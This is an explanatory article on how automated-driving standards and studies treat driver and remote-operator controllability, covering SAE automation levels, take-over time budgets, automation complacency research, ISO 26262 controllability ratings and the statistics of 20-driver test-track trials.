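# Controllability and human oversight in automated driving: how much control drivers and remote operators can exert

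## The roles people play in automated driving, and the time they have

Automated driving uses sensors, computers and motors to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle continuously, not only in an emergency. It includes systems that steer and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead on the motorway while the driver watches, as well as taxis with nobody at the wheel. Nearly all of these systems still depend on a person, who may sit behind the wheel, ready to correct the system or resume driving when it reaches its limits, or may work remotely, helping a vehicle that cannot determine how to continue. Safety engineers define controllability as the likelihood that the driver or other people involved will avoid harm once a hazardous event has begun, and the international standard ISO 26262 divides it into classes.

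Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries. The US road-safety regulator uses J3016's levels of automation in all its publications and regulatory actions, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the country's accident investigator.

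### Who must notice that something is wrong

The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination or route. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's job.

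SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a typical human driver could). Questions of human oversight arise mostly at Levels 2, 3 and 4. The quickest way to distinguish these three is by who must notice that something is wrong.

At Level 2, partial automation, the driver must watch both the road and the system at all times, and act as soon as the system does something wrong or fails to act. The system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, and the definition of Level 2 does not require it to warn the driver about the rest. Some Level 2 products let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, but drivers must still watch for both hazards on the road and failures of the automation, as the NTSB describes the duty.

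At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. It also checks whether those conditions still hold and whether it has a fault. When it cannot continue, it issues a take-over request, the signal for the person to resume driving. (SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand".) Until then the person, known as the fallback user, may look away. SAE International compares the request to a fire alarm, which people can hear without having watched it. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the fallback user should still feel it and take over, even without a request. They are not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

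At Level 4, high automation, no person has to notice anything. The system performs the whole driving task within set limits. If it develops a fault or reaches the end of suitable road, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its lane. A Level 4 car nearing the end of its motorway may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel, but if that person is asleep, the car will stop by itself. Level 3 cars do not guarantee this. Some can reach the shoulder when it is clear, and some will brake to a halt in their lane if the user never responds, but they are still designed to rely on the user.

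Carmakers and journalists sometimes talk about "Level 2-plus". One of the people behind the taxonomy told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that no such level exists, because the person in the seat either has to watch the road or does not.

A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system and its user to do, rather than what either manages to do on a given day. By SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 user who has dozed off is still the fallback user, and a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. The level identifies the person whose job it is to notice when they need to act, but predicting whether that person will notice requires separate evidence.

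### Five human roles

The supervising driver and the fallback user belong to Levels 2 and 3. Testing and driverless operation add three more roles.

| Role | Where the person is | Who performs the driving task | What should make the person act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Driver's seat | Driver and system together | The driver's own watch on the road and the system |
| Fallback user | Usually the driver's seat | The system, until the person takes over | A take-over request, or an obvious fault in the vehicle |
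| Safety driver | Driver's seat of a test vehicle | The system under test, until the person intervenes | The safety driver's own watch on the road and the system |
| Remote assistant | A distant workplace | The system, throughout | A situation the vehicle cannot manage alone |
| Remote driver | Anywhere but at the vehicle's own controls | The person, in whole or in part | The remote driver's own view of the road |

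A safety driver may be testing a prototype of a Level 4 system, which is meant to let a passenger sleep, but must watch it as closely as a Level 2 driver would. SAE International still classifies the car as Level 4 because the level depends on the design intent. It treats safety driving as a job that requires training. Its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls the role "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out an examination for the skills. The name also varies by country. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares legal and technical terms, lists "autonomous-vehicle test driver" for California and "safety driver" for Singapore.

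Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who drives the vehicle. A remote assistant supplies information or advice, while the system does all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The system still handles any braking needed after that. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and may be close to the vehicle. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks itself counts as a remote driver, because that person has to watch for hazards, such as a dog in the car's path, and release the button if one appears. Writers often use "teleoperation" for remote work of this sort, but so inconsistently that SAE International avoids the word.

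### Seconds and metres

Whatever their role, a person who steps in has a time budget, which is the time between the take-over request and the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. If the system gives no request, the budget can be measured from the critical event instead. Take-over time is the part of the budget that passes before the person first deliberately moves the wheel or a pedal.

When a Level 2 car on a motorway fails to respond to a stationary vehicle ahead, the driver has to notice a problem, look at the right part of the road, understand that the vehicle ahead is stationary and their own car is not slowing, decide whether to brake or steer, move their feet and hands, and keep the car stable through the manoeuvre. These steps can overlap, and a frightened driver may well brake before understanding what is happening, but they all have to fit into the time before the car reaches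 the stationary vehicle. A second spent looking up from a phone uses as much of the remaining distance as a second spent hesitating between braking and steering into the next lane.

A take-over request shortens the first step, but the fallback user, who may not have looked at the road for ten minutes, still has to complete the others. A remote driver also has to deal with latency, because the picture and the returning command both take time to arrive.

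The faster a car is moving, the farther it travels during a response. At 120 km/h it covers 33 metres each second, so it travels 100 metres during a 3-second response, before braking has any effect. At 50 km/h it travels 42 metres in the same time.

The car also needs distance to brake. At speed *v* and constant deceleration *a*, it stops in *v*²/2*a*. At 120 km/h, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, that is about 69 metres. If the stationary vehicle is 167 metres ahead, the time budget is 5 seconds. Subtracting the braking distance leaves about 97 metres, which gives the driver 2.9 seconds to notice, look, understand, decide and move. More generally, a driver who wants to stop short of an obstacle at distance *D* has *D*/*v* − *v*/2*a* seconds to respond. The second term is the amount by which braking reduces the time budget. It is 2.1 seconds here and grows in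 proportion to speed.

If the driver in this example takes 4 seconds, about one second too long, the car has only 33 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at roughly 87 km/h. Steering round it may need less room, but the driver has to check the next lane and the car becomes harder to keep stable. Take-over time does not measure how well the driver brakes or steers, so a driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into a lorry still has a short take-over time.

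SAE International says a Level 3 system should be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request, but it sets no exact time. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds.

### Why watching is hard

By this arithmetic, the best-placed person is one already watching the road. Psychologists had doubts about relying on such a person long before these cars were on sale. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers there automated what they could and left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. She argued that automation removes the conditions people need to do either.

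An experienced operator can change a setting in a few moves and bring the process smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer points of timing, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may take over as a novice. This matters because a take-over usually means that something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. An operator who takes over also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm must act on much less information.

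Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge bases this limit on vigilance experiments, which test how long people can look out for rare signals. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people do not closely check a machine that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

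Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that such trust makes people miss failures, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had described an early version of the experiment in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults used a simple computer flight simulation, keeping a target centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. A gauge went out of range 16 times in every ten-minute block. The software corrected most of these faults, and the researchers told participants that it was not fully reliable and that they should catch what it missed. For some participants it corrected 14 of the 16 faults in every block, for others it corrected 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and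 9 from block to block.

People with the changeable software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. People with the steady software did worse from the second block onwards. They improved when the researchers switched the software off for the last twenty minutes, but never caught up with the other group. In the 1993 experiments, which involved 40 people, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. The researchers called the lapse complacency, meaning roughly that people stop checking because they assume, without good reason, that all is well.

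Steady performance by the software, rather than a high success rate, made people worse at detecting its failures. In the 1992 version, people whose software always caught 14 faults did no worse than people whose software always caught 9. The 1993 experiments also found, more hopefully, that people detected the failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task, however the software behaved. This seems at odds with Bainbridge's half hour, but the sessions lasted only 30 minutes and a fault that needed a human came along every few minutes, so much more was happening than the "very little" she described. For drivers, the result suggests that the danger lies in a second task, such as using a phone or a navigation screen, which competes with the road for attention while the system gives the same smooth ride mile after mile.

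According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. This matters for safety drivers because their employers rely on selection and training.

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more rarely a car's automation fails, the less practised and watchful the person who must catch the failure will be. The experiments only partly support this, because their software missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, whereas a good Level 2 system may go for many hours without a dangerous error. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could still limit performance at a reliability of 99% or more, but they did not test this. Loss of skill is probably a smaller problem on the road than in a plant, since most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand on part of every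 trip. Lack of time is a larger problem, because some plant operators have several minutes to work out what is happening.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Perhaps the final irony, she wrote, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. An airline can schedule this training, but private motorists have nobody to arrange it for them. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, instead of relying on the operator. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

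## How ISO 26262 rates controllability

Carmakers follow a more graded rule than the one Bainbridge proposed. ISO 26262, which covers the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets them rely on drivers to handle some failures. The larger the share of drivers who could avoid harm, the less strictly a carmaker has to engineer the part that might fail. Engineers express this strictness as an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (most strict).

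ISO 26262 is not law in the United States or the European Union, but it matters in court. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that an EU manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it did nothing wrong. Some countries, including Germany, excuse a manufacturer that can prove nobody could have avoided or discovered the defect with the technology available at the time. Experts treat the standard as a more or less complete account of that technology.

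The idea of controllability is older than ISO 26262, which was first published in 2011. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022), a doctoral thesis on the safety of cars that share control with the driver, traces it to DRIVE, a set of European research projects in the early 1990s. The DRIVE researchers sorted failures into five levels, from nuisance to uncontrollable. Researchers in a later project, CAST, simulated some of the failures, and the results correlated with ratings that engineers had made at their desks beforehand.

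### From a fault to a grade

The current method is in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers the concept phase, before the details of hardware and software are settled. Engineers first describe what a function does, its limits and what it connects to. They then list the ways it could malfunction. For example, a system that steers could steer too much, too little, at the wrong moment or not at all.

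Engineers then pair each malfunction with a driving situation, because a malfunction that scrapes a wheel in a car park may kill somebody on a motorway. Each pair is called a hazardous event, which engineers rate for severity, exposure and controllability.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: at least 99% of people avoid harm |
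| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normal: at least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | (none) | High probability | (none) |

Severity describes the injuries if the crash happens. Exposure describes how often vehicles are in the driving situation, and E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Engineers assume the fault has occurred, so its likelihood does not affect the rating. The resulting ASIL determines how unlikely they have to make the fault.

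Controllability covers the driver, passengers and anyone near the car, so a pedestrian's chance of getting out of the way counts. The percentages come from a guidance annex and are not binding. C0 is for events that hardly threaten control, such as a sudden increase in radio volume.

Schildbach describes the driver assumed in these estimates as average, in a suitable condition to drive and with ordinary training. According to the standard's notes, this driver is not tired, holds a licence and obeys traffic law. Engineers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse of the vehicle. These two requirements rarely conflict in a car without automation, but they do once a steering system works well enough for drivers to stop watching it.

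Engineers find the ASIL by looking up the three classes in a table of 36 combinations. Schildbach's shortcut reproduces the table by adding the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any class, means "quality management", the ordinary good practice that applies to every part. Half of the combinations get this rating, and only S3 with E4 and C3 gives a D. A fault that could kill may therefore have no ASIL if the situation is rare or drivers can easily cope.

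The controllability percentages help explain why addition works. At most one person in a hundred fails to avoid harm at C1, at most one in ten at C2, and at C3 it could be everybody. The maximum failure rate rises about tenfold with each class, so adding class numbers is a rough way of multiplying probabilities. Adding them also means that a carmaker who rates an event C1 instead of C3 gets a grade two levels lower, for example B instead of D.

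Finally, engineers write a safety goal for each hazard, such as preventing the car from steering itself out of its lane. Each goal takes the highest ASIL its hazard received in any driving situation.

### The same fault with two drivers

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the whole procedure to a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They did this for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and rated five hazards across 48 driving situations. They used the first edition of the standard, but the second edition kept the same ASIL table for cars.

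For Level 2, Becker and colleagues made one set of ratings for systems designed to keep the driver engaged and another for systems that let attention wander. They knew of several reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems, and they doubted that a driver could always take over at once. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver steered about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration. Others suggested that a driver's attention could take some 10 seconds to return to the road. At 120 km/h, the car covers 23 metres in the first case and 333 metres in the second. In a companion report, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) class the disengaged driver as a possible foreseeable misuse case.

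NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), a volume of appendices, lists the ratings for each situation. These five are for a divided highway when the driver is not carrying out a manoeuvre.

| Fault and speed | Driver | S | E | C | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, 100–130 km/h | Engaged | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Too little steering, 100–130 km/h | Not engaged | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
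| Too little steering, up to 40 km/h | Engaged | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Too little steering, up to 40 km/h | Not engaged | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Too much steering, 100–130 km/h | Engaged | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

In the first two rows, the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. The crash is equally severe and the road equally common in both rows. Only the estimate of what the driver will do differs, and this raises the fault's rating from ASIL B to ASIL D. At low speed, where injuries are likely to be lighter, the same change raises the rating from no ASIL to ASIL B.

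Becker and colleagues gave too much steering a D whether or not the driver was engaged. A rough calculation suggests why. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the system stops steering at 120 km/h on a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car runs straight on and reaches the lane marking in about 1.2 seconds. If the system instead swerves on a straight road, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car reaches the marking in about 0.65 seconds and is moving sideways almost twice as fast. With so little time to react, a driver gains little from paying close attention.

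Across all the driving situations, four of the five hazards were rated B with an engaged driver and D with a disengaged one. These were too little steering, sudden loss of the system, a bad handover between system and driver, and interference with other systems in the car. At Level 3, where the user may look away, all five were rated D. Becker and colleagues reasoned that an alert might not come early enough for the user to resume control.

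A carmaker who wants the B rating therefore has to build a car that keeps its driver engaged, but the equipment that does this can also fail. Becker and colleagues listed 23 potential faults in the sensors that judge whether a driver is paying attention. One example in NHTSA's appendices is a sensor stuck on one reading, which could keep reporting an attentive driver after the driver has looked away. Having the system switch itself off when nobody is watching is also risky, because then neither the driver nor the system may be steering the car.

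### What two grades cost

A higher ASIL brings stricter requirements, including a lower limit on random hardware failures. Engineers measure these in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Schildbach gives the permitted target for a safety goal as 100 FIT at ASIL B and 10 FIT at ASIL D. For a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, those targets allow 40 and 4 dangerous failures a year, though he adds that finished systems usually do far better. All the hardware behind the safety goal has to share this allowance. An electronic control unit rated at 3 FIT, one of his examples, would use 30% of it at ASIL D and 3% at ASIL B.

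The standard sets rules for how companies develop software, because software does not wear out or fail at random. If several programs run on one control unit, developers must develop all of them to the highest ASIL among them, unless they can show that the programs cannot interfere with one another. That requires protected memory, a watchdog that checks timing, and safeguards on messages between control units. Companies can sometimes skip the development process by showing that a part has a good record on the road, but the incident rate they must demonstrate is a hundred times lower for ASIL D than for ASIL B.

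If a requirement is rated ASIL D, engineers may assign a lower ASIL to each of two parts, provided that each can meet the requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. They then have to build both parts and show that a single fault cannot disable both.

The larger expense arises because a car whose driver may not be watching cannot safely respond to a fault by switching off. Conventional car electronics mostly fail silently. The system detects a fault and shuts down, a warning light comes on, and the driver carries on without it. Schildbach points out that an automated vehicle cannot do this, because it has to keep driving after a fault. That usually requires a second way to steer and brake, with its own power supply.

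### The argument about attention

Critics of the method object that a good controllability rating depends on attention, which automation tends to erode. Suppose 3% of drivers are looking at a phone when the lane centring fails, and none of them recovers in time. At most 97% of drivers can then avoid harm, which rules out C1 however well the others react. If more than 10% are on their phones, C2 is ruled out too. When only a watching driver can handle an event, a C1 rating is therefore justified only if almost all drivers are watching almost all the time, and Parasuraman's experiments on complacency give little reason to expect that.

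Monkhouse describes a dichotomy in car safety, in which carmakers introduce automation because drivers make mistakes but rely on drivers as the last safeguard when the automation goes wrong. She finds several assumptions behind the ratings that made sense when people did all the driving. One is that drivers are always in charge of the car and so always know what is happening around it. Another is that turning off a faulty system leaves them with a car they can handle.

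Lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it strays, shows how these assumptions can fail. The driver who needs the correction has probably stopped paying attention, so relying on that driver to notice a fault is risky. Monkhouse adds that the new system may also make older ratings unreliable. Engineers may have rated a loss of power steering assuming that the driver was steering at the time.

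The other complaint is that the ratings are largely a matter of judgement. Specialists combine their knowledge of a system with their experience of how cars handle, and agree on a class. Monkhouse defends this for conventional cars, because the industry has changed its products slowly and drivers have used much the same controls for a century. The resulting limits can be precise. One in her thesis is that an engine must not exceed the acceleration the driver has requested by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second. Another, derived from studies of how drivers respond, limits the difference in power between the two sides of a car with a motor in each wheel to 30 kilowatts per tonne. Engineers can also test participants in automated cars, but they have far less experience to draw on when they judge how well a driver can respond after an hour hands-free.

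NHTSA's tables show how much a judgement can matter. In the ratings for a disengaged driver, too little steering is C3 on an open highway but C0, with no ASIL, when the driver is carrying out a manoeuvre such as a lane change. Presumably the analysts assumed that people who are changing lanes must be paying attention. That assumption is fair if the driver is steering, but much less safe in a car that changes lanes by itself.

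*Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, also reports that after nearly 20 years of work with the standard, companies still vary in how they understand and apply it. Some treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and people quote ASILs without the context that gives them meaning.

Defenders of the method reply that engineers can choose C3 if they doubt that the driver could control the car. The method then assumes no help from the driver and errs on the side of caution. Schildbach expects C3 to become the general rule from Level 3 upwards, since the person in the car may be unable to control it. Becker and colleagues used C3 for Levels 4 and 5 because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals.

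This answer is good for those levels but weaker for Level 2, where the driver's formal duty to watch the road gives a carmaker grounds for a C1 rating, which lowers the required ASIL by two grades compared with C3. Carmakers rarely publish their hazard analyses, so outsiders mostly cannot tell which kind of driver a carmaker assumed for a given product.

### Hazards without a fault

Even a C3 rating only makes faults rarer. Part 3 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but not nominal performance, which is how well the system works when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may lose a faded lane marking in low sun, and the car may then drift out of its lane even though every component is working as designed. This could happen as easily with an ASIL D system as with an ASIL B one.

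ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise from the limits of a working system and from foreseeable misuse, including by drivers who trust the system more than they should. ISO published it as a full standard in 2022, after an earlier specification.

Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, that could turn a limitation into a hazard. They evaluate the risk, change the design or restrict where the system will operate, and then test whether the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a qualitative standard. Two years after the study of faults, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applied this kind of analysis to a Level 3 motorway system.

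As defenders say, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together cover far more than ISO 26262 alone. A carmaker who applied both would have to consider a driver on a phone even if the electronics were sound. But Monkhouse notes that ISO 21448 borrows the risk classes of ISO 26262, so somebody still has to estimate what the driver will do. Engineers still find hazards largely by thought experiment, and they now have many more to think of because weather, road layout and other people's behaviour can all be triggers. There can be more combinations than a team can work through. ISO 21448 covers inattentive drivers, but it gives no figures for how many drivers are inattentive or how quickly they recover.

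### Controllability when nobody is driving

Other engineers complain that the method is too strict. In *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a paper for SAE International, Shah and Ibarra (2025) argue for companies whose parts have nothing to do with automation. Such a part has the same functions and fails in the same ways whether a person or a computer is driving. In an automated vehicle, however, the human whose presence justified a lower rating may be missing. The analyst then has to rate the hazardous event uncontrollable or depart from the standard by using another method. Rating it uncontrollable raises the ASIL, so development costs more and the supplier finds it harder to sell one part for both kinds of vehicle.

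Shah and Ibarra propose redefining controllability so that it also works when no human can intervene. They acknowledge two difficulties with this. The new definition has to cover vehicles with and without a human who can intervene, and it has to preserve the principles of the old one to avoid introducing new risks.

Their complaint about cost is fair, but a higher rating for an unchanged part is not necessarily a mistake. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a brake fault that makes an ordinary car swerve can have a fairly low ASIL because analysts assume that the driver has working steering and can correct the swerve. If a carmaker removes the driver, the brakes are no worse than before, but the car loses the steering correction that made the fault tolerable.

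Whether the rating should rise then depends on what replaces the driver. An automated system that detects the swerve and steers against it within a few tenths of a second might do better than most people, and a revised definition could take that into account. Becker and colleagues did not assume any such help at Levels 4 and 5, because no rule required manufacturers to fit it. The present standard already offers some relief to carmakers that do fit it, because they can split the requirement between independent parts if they can prove that the backup works. A new definition would be most useful where that route is too rigid, but it would be dangerous if it let companies assume that the automation will cope, as they have assumed drivers will.

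Monkhouse proposes keeping controllability for Levels 1 to 4 but treating it as shared by the driver and the automation. Her method adapts systems-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers list every command that a person or machine can give and ask how it could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, too early or too late. The analyst first sets out which driving skills the system supplies and which it leaves to the driver, then looks for ways the driver and the system could fail together, including delays while a person works out what has happened, chooses a response and carries it out.

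She also shows how heavily the old wording relies on there being a driver. A conventional safety goal might forbid acceleration beyond what the driver demands, which is meaningless when nobody is driving. She suggests goals that somebody outside the car could check, such as keeping a stated gap to the vehicle ahead. Her evidence is still thin, because she carried out most of the case studies herself, with engineers from the self-driving company Oxbotica helping on the most automated one, and she presents the method as a proof of concept. The method might lead a team to discover that drivers could be slow to understand a failure, but the team would still have to measure the delay.

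HORIBA MIRA expected the third edition of ISO 26262 to be published in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. On 14 October 2026, ISO sent a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, which covers hardware, to national standards bodies for a 12-week ballot that runs into January 2027. It opened the ballot on Part 10, the explanatory guide, the same day. The German standards body, DIN, lists the hazard analysis part in *Road vehicles* under a new title, "Product development at the item level". The scope of the Part 5 draft still excludes nominal performance, which suggests that the division of labour with ISO 21448 will stay.

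ISO is developing some of its guidance for automated vehicles outside ISO 26262. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, first issued in 2025, covers design, testing and operation at Levels 3 and 4, and a working group has already drafted a replacement. *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* is an unpublished guideline for cars with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. It covers only manual driving with the driver holding the wheel, and excludes the misuse of hands-free driving.

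## How controllability is tested on drivers

A carmaker that rates a fault C2 is claiming that at least 90% of people could avoid harm. It can check the claim by exposing ordinary drivers to the fault and counting how many cope. The best-known version of this test uses 20 drivers who do not expect the fault, and all 20 must keep control.

The test comes from RESPONSE, three European research projects that ran from 1998 to 2008. Advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) promised to make roads safer, but technical limits and questions of liability were delaying their sale, according to *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021). RESPONSE 2 (2004) set out to turn two legal terms, "reasonable safety" and "duty of care", into requirements that engineers could follow. Ford coordinated the work, and the core team included Audi, BMW,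 Bosch and DaimlerChrysler. The team proposed a voluntary code, which appeared as RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009). Engineers who follow it can consult a panel of experts, use a simulator, employ professional test drivers or hold a "car clinic", in which ordinary drivers try the system.

### Twenty drivers on a test track

The German engineering company fka applied the 20-driver rule to steer-by-wire cars in *Conducting subject studies for the DIN working group Steer-by-Wire* (2022). Carmakers and suppliers paid for the work and provided six cars. Their experts had tuned the steering faults to a level they considered C0, the mildest class. fka then tested whether ordinary drivers could handle these faults.

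For each car, fka invited 28 people, to be sure of 20 valid results. An agency recruited men and women aged 20 to 65 who drove at least 2,500 kilometres a year. Staff told them the study was collecting examples of human driving to make automated cars drive more naturally. Staff introduced the person in the passenger seat, who was there to trigger the faults, as the one recording the data.

The drivers followed lanes of traffic cones along a straight at 80 km/h, round a circle at 50 km/h and through a slalom at 60 km/h. After two practice laps they drove six more, with one fault in the third of these and a different one in the sixth. In one car the steering wheel locked for a tenth of a second, and in another the front wheels turned from side to side on their own for 2.1 seconds.

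A driver failed if the fault made them touch even one cone, and a combination of car and fault failed if one driver failed. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, and two failed because of one driver each. In the remaining combination, all 15 drivers with valid results passed, but bad weather and technical problems had left too few results to judge it.

Whether a driver passes depends partly on their position in the lane. Someone who already drives close to one side can touch a cone and fail after a small deviation, while a driver in the middle can drift further and still pass. The two drivers who failed had not handled the fault noticeably worse than the others. fka defends this pass criterion by arguing that people who keep to one side on a track probably do so on the road too.

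Drivers' own ratings would have been a poor measure of controllability. One of the two drivers who failed rated the fault 2 on a scale from 0 (nothing noticed) to 10 (uncontrollable). Drivers rated 10 of the 279 valid fault events as dangerous but stayed between the cones in all 10.

A more doubtful choice was to exclude people who touched cones unusually often when there was no fault. In several cases, a single bad lap was enough to exclude someone. The aim was to separate the effect of the fault from that of clumsy driving, but clumsy drivers also use the roads, and leaving them out probably raises the pass rate.

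### What twenty passes prove

Suppose a share *p* of all drivers could cope with a fault. If a company tests *n* drivers chosen at random and they respond independently, the chance that all of them cope is *pⁿ*. If *p* were 80%, all drivers in a test of 20 would cope only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that the true share is above 80%.

By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a good result less than 5% likely. The lowest value they cannot reject is the one for which *pⁿ* = 0.05, so the lower 95% bound on the true pass rate is

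*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 drivers this gives 86%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of drivers needed to support a given claim, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln *p*. Showing 90% takes 29 drivers (28.4 rounded up), and showing 99% takes 299. In both cases, every driver must pass. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* drivers pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

After twenty passes, as many as 14% of drivers could still fail, whereas C2 allows at most 10%. The committee behind ISO 26262 still accepts twenty passes as adequate evidence for C2, treating them as proof that 85% of drivers would pass. fka even defines C2 as more than 85%. A carmaker would need only nine more drivers to pass to show the full 90%, so cost is a weak reason to stop at 20.

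Skipping the test is much easier to justify at C1, where the committee acknowledges that a test may need too many people to be feasible. Experts usually choose between C1 and C2 by judgement instead, although the choice can change the ASIL by one grade. The nine clean results in the steer-by-wire study were consistent with C0, but the groups were too small to prove even C1.

A good design can also fail a small test. This table shows how often all the drivers in a test would pass, depending on the true share of drivers who can cope.

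| True share who can cope | 20 drivers | 29 drivers | 299 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 5% | Almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 23% | Almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

A fault that 95% of drivers can handle easily meets the definition of C2, yet it would fail the 20-driver test almost two-thirds of the time. A company can design the test to allow one failure, but it then needs 46 drivers to show that 90% can handle the fault and 473 to show that 99% can. It cannot fairly repeat the same test until it passes. If only 88% of drivers can handle a fault, which is too few for C2, it has an 8% chance of passing one test and a 21% chance of passing at least one of three.

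Researchers can also use a continuous measure, such as reaction time or swerving. In *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) calculate how many tests are needed to show that a system's average score is no worse than a safety threshold. If the true average is better than the threshold by a fifth of a standard deviation, 156 to 397 tests are needed, depending on the accepted risk of error. If it is better by a tenth, 620 to 1,580 are needed. But a controllability rating is about the few drivers who crash, and a good average can hide them.

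There is also no agreed threshold for a safe take-over. Westerhuis and colleagues contrast this with drink-driving, where a study of about 6,000 people involved in collisions and more than 7,000 others gave lawmakers a solid basis for alcohol limits.

### Test drivers and real drivers

The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of drivers and behave as they would on an ordinary trip. Volunteers often come from a narrow group. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study of partial automation, used 24 students and researchers from Delft University of Technology, all aged 23 to 36 and none wearing glasses. Such a sample may be enough to compare two designs, but it cannot show what 90% of the public would do.

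Volunteers on a test track also expect something to happen. They know they are being watched, and fka found them very attentive. The cover story, uneventful laps and varied timing of the faults were meant to preserve surprise, but fka accepts that they did not fully solve the problem.

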